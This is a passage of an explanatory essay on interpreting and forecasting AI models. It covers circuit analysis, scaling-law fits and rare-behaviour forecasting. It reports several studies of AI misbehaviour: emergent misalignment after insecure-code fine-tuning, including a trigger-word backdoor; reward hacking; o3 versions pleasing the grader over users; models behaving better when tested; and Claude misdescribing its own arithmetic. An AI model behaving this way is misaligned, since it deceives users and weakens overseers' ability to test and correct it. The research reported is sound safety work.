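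| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

An F above 1 means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. Edge Pruning's circuit has an F of almost 1.5 and reproduces the fewest of the model's errors.

The researchers then looked for components missing from the 26-head circuit. They searched 3,574 candidates, each one attention head at one position in the sentence, and selected 63. They tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of these errors and the enlarged one 75.1 percent, while agreement on the model's right answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. The gain depended on which components the researchers added, since random additions of a similar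 structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors, and shifting every score towards the repeated name reproduced 20 percent.

Some of the added components show why the model makes mistakes. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. GPT-2 small and the enlarged circuit both continue with "Courtney", but the 26 heads give "Sara". For the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads draw from the object with what they would draw from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement while holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects how strongly the model steers away from the giver's name, although the procedure of crossing out repeated names does not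 involve the object. The experiment does not show what it is about a bone that has this effect.

Part of the gap between right answers and errors can be explained by how close the model's choices are. Its errors tend to occur where its two best answers are nearly tied, and there a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with right answers on which the model's margin was equally narrow. The pairing made little difference for the 26 heads, which matched 94.9 percent of the close right answers and 14.8 percent of the paired errors, a gap of 80 points. For EAP-IG's circuit, the gap fell from 57 points to about 40.

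In other models and tasks, the gap between how often a circuit matched the model's right answers and how often it matched its errors sometimes vanished. One circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, for multiple-choice science questions, matched 80 percent of the model's right answers overall but only 46.7 percent of the close ones, compared with 54.9 percent of the errors. That circuit was unreliable on close calls whether the model was right or wrong. In a task about documenting Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 percent of the errors and 65.6 percent of the right answers. A smaller gap does not always mean a better circuit. For a hand-built circuit on the Python task, a different way of choosing replacement values cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77 to 47 percent.

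Whether the 26 heads are complete enough depends on the contrast to be explained. They give a reasonable account of why GPT-2 small usually prefers "Mary" to "John" in these templates, but they do not explain why it preferred "Courtney" to "Sara", which is the kind of question people have when they investigate an AI system after a failure. Anyone using a circuit to diagnose failures should therefore report separately how often it agrees with the model when the model errs, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. They regard this test as necessary but not sufficient. In another model, a fixed correction to the output scores raised error agreement from 38.5 to 62.8 percent, even though such a correction describes no mechanism.

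The study needed a large record of GPT-2 small's outputs to identify the model's errors, but no information about how the model was trained. The number of errors varies with the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), another study of GPT-2 small on this task, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent, compared with 99.3 percent in the original experiment.

### Backup heads and unstable circuits

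Wang and colleagues already knew in 2022 that their account was incomplete. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5 percent because eight other heads took over the copying. Before the ablation, four of these eight already behaved much like the name movers, while the rest did other things, such as attending to both names equally. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

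In the intact model, the name movers are the heads that most directly raise the right name's score. The small drop after their ablation does not mean that they were unimportant, as with the mice whose brain activity recovered after researchers silenced one side.

Because of this self-repair, Wang and colleagues tested whether their explanation was complete as well as faithful. If a model contains two identical circuits, an explanation that mentions only one can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but will wrongly imply that the model fails without that circuit. They therefore removed the same heads from the proposed circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets for which the logit gaps of the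 circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original gap.

The circuit researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and others in which the circuits found with EAP-IG changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased. At least some parts of those circuits must therefore reflect the wording of the examples.

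Their remedy is to run the search many times, each time deleting a random selection of the examples, and to count how often each component appears. A component that appears in nearly every run goes in, one that appears in almost none stays out, and the method makes no decision about the rest. If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the decision is guaranteed, with high statistical confidence, to survive any r changes to the examples, where

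r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this is 5.67, so r is 5, and adding, deleting or replacing five examples could not reverse the decision. In GPT-2 small, the filtered circuits had up to 80 percent fewer connections than the unfiltered ones and were at least as accurate. In image models, the method removed parts that reflected quirks of the examples, such as a unit for birds in a circuit for crocodiles.

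The guarantee is useful but narrow. It covers five changes, far fewer than paraphrasing every prompt would make. It also concerns only whether the search would pick the same components again, and a search can consistently give a wrong account of what those components do.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. For example, if researchers alter a layer's activations and a chatbot refuses more often, they have shown the alteration's effect on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the alteration will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). Similarly, when ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, another circuit might explain that behaviour equally well, a problem that is already severe in small XOR networks.

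Joshi and colleagues are right about what a single experiment can support, but researchers can support a broader claim by varying their interventions. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, chose their 63 additions using average replacement values, then tested them with values taken from individual sentences. The additions raised agreement on errors from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and agreement on right answers from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. The gain on errors was smaller than with average values, but the result makes it less likely that the additions were an artefact of one kind of ablation.

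### Models trained to have small circuits

The name-picking circuit is messy partly because almost every weight in an ordinary model is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers changed the model rather than the method of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

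They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, and found the smallest circuit that could do each task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Performance on a task held up when they ablated everything outside its circuit, but dropped severely when they ablated only the circuit.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest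 of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. With so few connections to trace, the researchers are optimistic that people could understand the circuit without examples chosen for this task.

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects every opening bracket, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers saw that this method must fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give 0.05, so a long nested list produces a lower average than a short flat one. The complete model did fail in this way when they tested it on long nested lists. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

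The explanation predicted particular errors on inputs outside the original test, which is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, though a shared weakness doesn't prove it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. For analysis by hand, the researchers chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Even among these, the bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation-mark one, with hundreds of connections to other parts of the model. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

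The work might still help with ordinary models. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They call this result preliminary. The findings may also extend to more of each sparse model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This goes beyond explaining a circuit for a single task, since one weight may belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

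In these experiments, the developers controlled how the model was built, so they could choose a kind of training that left fewer connections to search. This made the model's mechanism easier to find, but they still had to discover the circuits by experiment.

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

Anthropic's researchers have worked on ordinary models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of units can be impossible to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is made of millions of features. Only a few are active at any moment, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or state capitals.

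The substitute is a rough copy of the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, all of which the original got right without being very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at every step so that the output matches the original exactly, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. They can then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. Pruning the graph to the most influential tenth of its nodes loses about 20 percent of the behaviour it accounted for.

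The corrections force the outputs to agree, so their agreement is not evidence for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a graph as a set of hypotheses to test by altering the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation by intervening on the model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph contained an intermediate step for Texas, which suggests that the model did not rely only on a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is more informative than an ablation that only stops the model from answering correctly, because few interventions would make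 it name the capital of California. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The method has also produced results that contradicted its users' expectations. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model does not plan its rhymes. They found instead that features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active before the model began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

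Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them insight they found satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those, they write, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reading a graph took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. The case studies are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but poor evidence of how often it uses them. Some of the confirming experiments are also weaker than they appear, because the procedure guarantees that certain effects inside the model will agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final output.

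The graphs take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns too. The sparse-model researchers at OpenAI consider this progress, but note that it does not usually produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

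Other groups can now repeat such studies. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making the graphs on open-weight models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since replicated and extended the work. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who introduce the results, think understanding these models is closer to biology than to engineering, because nobody programmed their mechanisms.

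The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, which let them compare the mechanism with the model's own description of its method. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the rough estimate were in the nineties, a last digit of 5 would make the answer 95. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1.

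Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without such a guide. The model need not be hiding anything. Still, a model's account of how it works is only another output, and in this case it described a plausible mechanism that the researchers did not find.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. The model uses this module for sums and for calendar questions, such as which month comes six months after August. Researchers also found circles in small networks trained only on modular addition, so at least one mechanism from those simple systems resembles one in a model with eight billion weights.

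Claude's two parallel paths and the schoolbook method both give 95 for 36 + 59, but they would go wrong in different ways. A missed carry in the schoolbook method would give 85, whereas a fault in Claude's last-digit path might give 94 or 96.

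## Predicting behaviour without knowing the mechanism

Someone who knows how Claude adds 36 and 59 can guess what its wrong answers will look like, but anyone can estimate how often it gets sums wrong by giving it a thousand sums and counting the errors. Before training a model, developers also use its size and the amount of training data to forecast how well it will perform. Neither kind of forecast requires knowledge of the model's internal parts, and some are accurate enough to raise the question of what a mechanistic explanation adds.

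### The scaling law

The best-known forecasts concern loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of 1.95.

In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). They fitted this formula to the final losses:

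L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size and from the limited data. The exponents α and β determine how fast those two losses shrink as N and D grow. The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

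In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the team's charts, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants were wrong.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Forecast loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's team | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

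With the corrected constants, N^α is about 5,915 and D^β is about 27,740. The forecast is 1.8172 + 482.01/5,915 + 2,085.43/27,740 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97.

The two forecasts are close, but they lead to different decisions. Doubling the parameters takes about as much computing as doubling the data. Under the original constants, doubling Chinchilla's data would lower its loss by 0.025 and doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.018, so adding data looks like the better use of computing. Under the corrected constants, each would lower the loss by about 0.017. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla.

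This happened because Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, so the program searching for the best constants stopped too early. The same mistake made the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the margins of error it reported.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's constants hardly change under different ways of counting a model's parameters. But *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the formula again, using 217 of the smaller runs, and the resulting constants predict a loss of 2.02 for Chinchilla.

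*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* treats scaling laws as among the field's best-established regularities. Within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a predictable curve that depends only on compute, data and model size. But nobody knows why the curve has this shape or what sets its exponents, and no theory can reliably calculate them from the data and architecture of a realistic model. Developers therefore must train a series of small models to forecast the loss of a large one. The formula summarises past results, as Hodgkin and Huxley's equation did before anyone had isolated the channels in the nerve membrane.

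Extending the curve a long way is risky. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, fits of equal quality gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best constants, but in a set of artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

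These factors are large because the curve is flat. Under the corrected constants, giving Chinchilla ten times as much computing, split evenly between size and data, would lower its loss by 0.053, which is also the gap between the original and corrected forecasts. A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss to within 3 percent and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the computing needed to reach a particular loss.

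### Loss, test scores and single answers

Few people outside AI companies care about loss. They want to know whether a model can do a task or whether its next answer will be right, and they can't determine either from loss, which is an average over billions of tokens.

Task scores are harder to forecast than loss, partly because many tasks require a model to get several steps right in a row. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task in 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it completes 60 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. Steady progress on the steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score.

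Merging many tests into one index smooths out some of these jumps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The trend was a useful guide to the general level of AI systems, but it did not show which tasks the new model would be able to do.

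Predicting one particular answer is harder still, even when the task is easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in the same family share a task and its logic but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

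The researchers calculated two scores. The usual score is the chance that a single answer is right. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. Suppose a model answers each question in a family six times and makes one mistake in the 24 answers. Its usual score is 23/24, or 96 percent. But a random choice of four of the six answers to the question it once got wrong will avoid the mistake only a third of the time, so its consistency score for that family is 33 percent.

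The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right. Their consistency scores averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29 points behind on consistency. Much of the difference between single-answer and consistency scores arises because 16 answers give a model 16 chances to fail. The rates are not typical of everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong.

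More important for prediction, a model's failure on one question was only a weak sign that it would fail on the others in the family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8 percent chance of answering the same question correctly four times. Its consistency score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4 percent, if its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, and close to 93.8 percent if they always occurred together. The actual score was 80.5 percent, so a tester who sees this model fail to count the mugs in one picture learns little about whether it will count them correctly in a similar one.

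Human intuition is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects, which people find easy. Other models' results are more useful, because different models tend to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and the models made hardly any errors on the other three. Someone who knew this could have made a good guess about the next model's answer without knowing why that version is hard.

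### Forecasting rare behaviour

Single answers matter most when they could do serious harm. A test of 10,000 attempts that finds no harmful answers is still compatible with a rate of nearly 3 in 10,000, or almost 300,000 harmful answers in a billion requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict rare misbehaviour from a small test. The method estimates the probability, however small, that a model would misbehave on each prompt, rather than recording only whether it does. The highest probabilities in the sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows. Researchers can describe this pattern with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

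Each time the number of prompts grows by the same factor, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance (10⁻³). The exponent has halved, so the worst of a million prompts should have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3 percent. A developer who has tested only 10,000 prompts would then have reason to expect the model to produce dangerous instructions after release.

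The forecasts remained accurate for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had used to make them. They covered behaviours such as helping to synthesise dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. But the method depends on the test prompts resembling those that people send later. It would underestimate the danger from someone who searches for a prompt that triggers the behaviour, or from a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. It also predicts how bad the worst prompt will be but does not identify that prompt.

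### A known recipe with a surprising result

All these forecasts concern behaviour that researchers had already thought to measure, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody was looking for. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They gave OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI.

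They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions chosen for the main test, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

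In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the flawed code. Compared with the insecure-code model, a model that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests was much more willing to help with such requests but less likely to volunteer hostile views, so training on insecure code had done more than remove safeguards.

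In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger word. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time when the trigger was present, and almost never without it. Someone who tested it only without the trigger would have predicted that it was safe.

The researchers knew every example in the extra training, and they also found the effect in models with public weights. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and included the real results among them. Most rated the real results as highly surprising. This is strong evidence that knowing a training recipe, even one as simple as this, does not let experts predict its effects.

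Researchers have since offered explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team compared a model's activations before and after such training and found a feature that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a single pattern of activity taken from one misaligned model could suppress misalignment in models trained on different harmful data.

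These results suggest that the model already had some general representation of a malicious speaker, and that training made it behave more like that speaker. The same group reported in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) that a model could learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but that they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The model could fit the training data with a smaller change to its weights by becoming generally malicious. This partly explains why the training had such broad effects, but nobody could have used it to predict that a fifth of the answers would be misaligned.

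The explanations do support the rough prediction that rewarding bad conduct in other training could have similar effects. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* cites a case in which misalignment emerged after a model learned reward hacking, or getting high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the marking. The post also argues that training determines a model's motives less than its actions. Several motives can produce the same rewarded action, and developers can check the action far more easily than the motive.

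### From training conditions to traits

Some researchers want to predict such traits before training starts. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as a form of natural selection in which cognitive patterns, or computations inside the model that influence its actions, spread or die out. A pattern's success depends on how much reward it leads to and how likely it was before training. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests that this vocabulary might allow better predictions because it describes what training acts on.

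The simplest version uses an equation from evolutionary biology. If a pattern appears in a share q of attempts and earns g more reward than the alternative, q grows at a rate proportional to q(1 − q)g. For the same g, the share of a pattern that appears in half of all attempts grows about 25 times as fast as that of one that appears in 1 percent.

*Physics of RL* extends this idea to the question of when a model will become a reward-seeker, meaning one that habitually thinks about how its work will be graded and acts accordingly. If training covers only one kind of task, the model may do just as well by learning that task. But skill at one task may be of little use in another, whereas working out what the grader will reward could help in all of them. If so, the model can practise reward-seeking in every new kind of task, but each local skill only in its own. In the toy model, reward-seeking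 therefore comes to dominate once training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that the skill a model gains without thinking about the grader doesn't help when it does think about the grader. A commenter points out that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The argument therefore shows why general strategies might spread, but we would need further evidence that reward-seeking is one of them.

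Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, measures training pressures instead of relying on toy models. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers, who also come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework in several reinforcement learning set-ups. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. If this holds for the largest models, developers could estimate in advance which changes to training would make an unwanted trait spread. They would first have to name the trait and find a way to detect it, which is difficult when the trait is unexpected, as hostility to humans was in a model trained on insecure code.

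Other results show that these forecasts depend heavily on how often a model already takes an action before training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models played games in which a key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. Although the models earned most of their rewards with the key, training generally moved them towards the better choice and closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap between their original rewards and the best possible. But where they rarely tried the hammer, training had few successes with it to reinforce, and cut their already small probability of choosing it by between a quarter and a half.

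Chance also affects how a model turns out. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it choose its own rewards. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings, some produced word salad, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong presents this as a toy project, and rewards that a model chooses for itself constrain it much less than ordinary ones do. Still, if random variation can matter this much, a theory of such training could at most predict the odds of each outcome.

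It may even be possible to predict a model's weights without understanding them. Yuchen reports in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the most important part of the change in the weights follows a nearly straight line during reinforcement learning. Extending the line from an early stage of training made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance. Someone could use this method to approximate the finished model before training ends, but would still know as little about its mechanism as its developers usually do.

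### Whether reliable prediction is enough

For some purposes, reliable forecasts of a model's behaviour are enough without an explanation. Companies have used scaling laws to plan very expensive training runs without knowing why the laws hold, much as aircraft designers once chose propellers from tables of test results.

The argument fails when conditions change in a way that matters to the mechanism. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe two well-known examples. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. In the other, a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Either system's past record would have supported confident forecasts as long as the coin stayed in place and the X-rays came from the same hospitals.

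A change can also be much less obvious than a moved coin. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its consistency score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent, although its weights were the same. A company that tested the model at one setting and sold it at another would be relying on a forecast made for different conditions.

Behavioural tests can also reveal such problems. Moving the coin would expose the agent's habit without anyone examining its weights. Højmark and colleagues used a similar approach with versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then watched which it did. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In ordinary training, pleasing the grader and helping the user usually call for the same answer,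 so the models' earlier behaviour could not have shown which of the two they were doing.

To design an experiment like this, however, researchers need to suspect a particular alternative, and knowing the mechanism can help them find one. OpenAI's researchers tested their sparse model on long nested lists because its circuit averaged the opening brackets. Correct answers on short lists would have given them no reason to try this. A partial explanation can be enough for this purpose. Someone who knows that the pneumonia program responds to signs of the hospital can realise that its old score no longer applies at a new hospital, without understanding the program's other parts or being able to forecast the new score accurately.

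## What engineers of other machines knew and did without

Builders of other machines have often had to rely on incomplete knowledge too. Their case histories can show that a particular combination of knowledge was enough for a particular machine. We can't generalize from these cases, because people tend to remember the machines that succeeded, and because engines and medicines differ from neural networks in many ways.

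### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which first pumped water from a mine in 1712, let steam into a cylinder and then condensed it with a jet of cold water. This left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The builders of these engines knew what each part was for and could repair or replace it. They knew how to build an engine, had a mechanistic explanation of how it worked, and could predict from experience roughly how much water it would lift.

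Early steam engineers lacked a correct theory of heat, which many scientists of the eighteenth century took to be a weightless fluid. James Watt nevertheless found the steam engine's main fault in the 1760s, while repairing a small model of one. He measured how much steam the model used at each stroke, and it was several times the volume of the cylinder. The cold water used to condense the steam also chilled the cylinder, so most of the new steam condensed while warming it up again. Watt had to know where the heat was going to find a solution, but he did not need to know what heat is. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

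Without a theory, though, nobody could say how good an engine could possibly be. The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In its modern form, with temperatures in kelvins, the rule is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), no engine can turn more than 16 percent of the heat into work. With steam at 180 °C, the limit is 31 percent. Steam that hot is at about ten times atmospheric pressure, and engineers in Cornwall had already learned by trial that high-pressure steam saved coal. But they could not tell whether a disappointing engine was badly made or close to its limit. Other inventors replaced steam with alcohol vapour or hot air, unaware that changing the fluid does not raise the limit.

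High pressure also made boilers more dangerous, and explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. Thermodynamics would have prevented few of these deaths, since the usual causes were weak or corroded plates, low water and jammed safety valves. Inspectors could reduce the danger without thermodynamics by filling a boiler with cold water and raising the pressure well above the working level.

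### Propellers from tables

Aircraft designers in the 1910s could make propellers and knew roughly how they worked, with each section of a blade acting as a small wing. But they could not use this explanation to calculate a new design's performance accurately enough to choose between propellers. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University therefore measured the performance of model propellers in a wind tunnel, and one of their early reports covers tests of 48 models.

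Durand and Lesley systematically varied the dimensions that define a propeller blade's shape, the speed of the air and the speed of rotation, according to Just Car Guy's *The Durand Lesley Propeller Collection* (2015), a blog post about the surviving models. Engineers used this method widely, but historians paid it little attention until Walter Vincenti made it a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Vincenti treats the tests as an example of how engineers can get the data they need for a design when they have no adequate theory to calculate it.

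Durand and Lesley still needed some theory to apply results from a small model to a full-size propeller. If two propellers have the same shape, their blades meet the air at the same angles whenever this ratio is the same:

J = V / (n·D)

A propeller's advance ratio is J = V/(nD), where V is the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. An aircraft flying at 45 metres per second with a 2.4-metre propeller making 25 turns per second has a J of 0.75. A 0.9-metre model propeller in a 15-metre-per-second wind has the same J at about 22 turns per second, so its efficiency should be similar.

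The two propellers still differ in blade-tip speed. Rotation moves the tips of the full-size blades at about 188 metres per second, but those of the model at only 63. Air behaves differently as blade speeds approach the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, and the ratio J does not reflect this.

Engineers had to test propellers in flight to find out how their performance differed from that of wind tunnel models. Durand and Lesley (1926) compared the two kinds of test in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*. Mixson (1928) reported on five full-size propellers flown on the same aeroplane. They were consistently less efficient in flight than in model tests, probably mainly because of their higher tip speeds.

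Without the theory, designers therefore lost some performance and had to do a great deal of testing. They could tolerate this because a propeller slightly less efficient than its table indicated would make an aeroplane slower but rarely make it crash. They could also measure the shortfall and correct for it.

### Why a bicycle stays up

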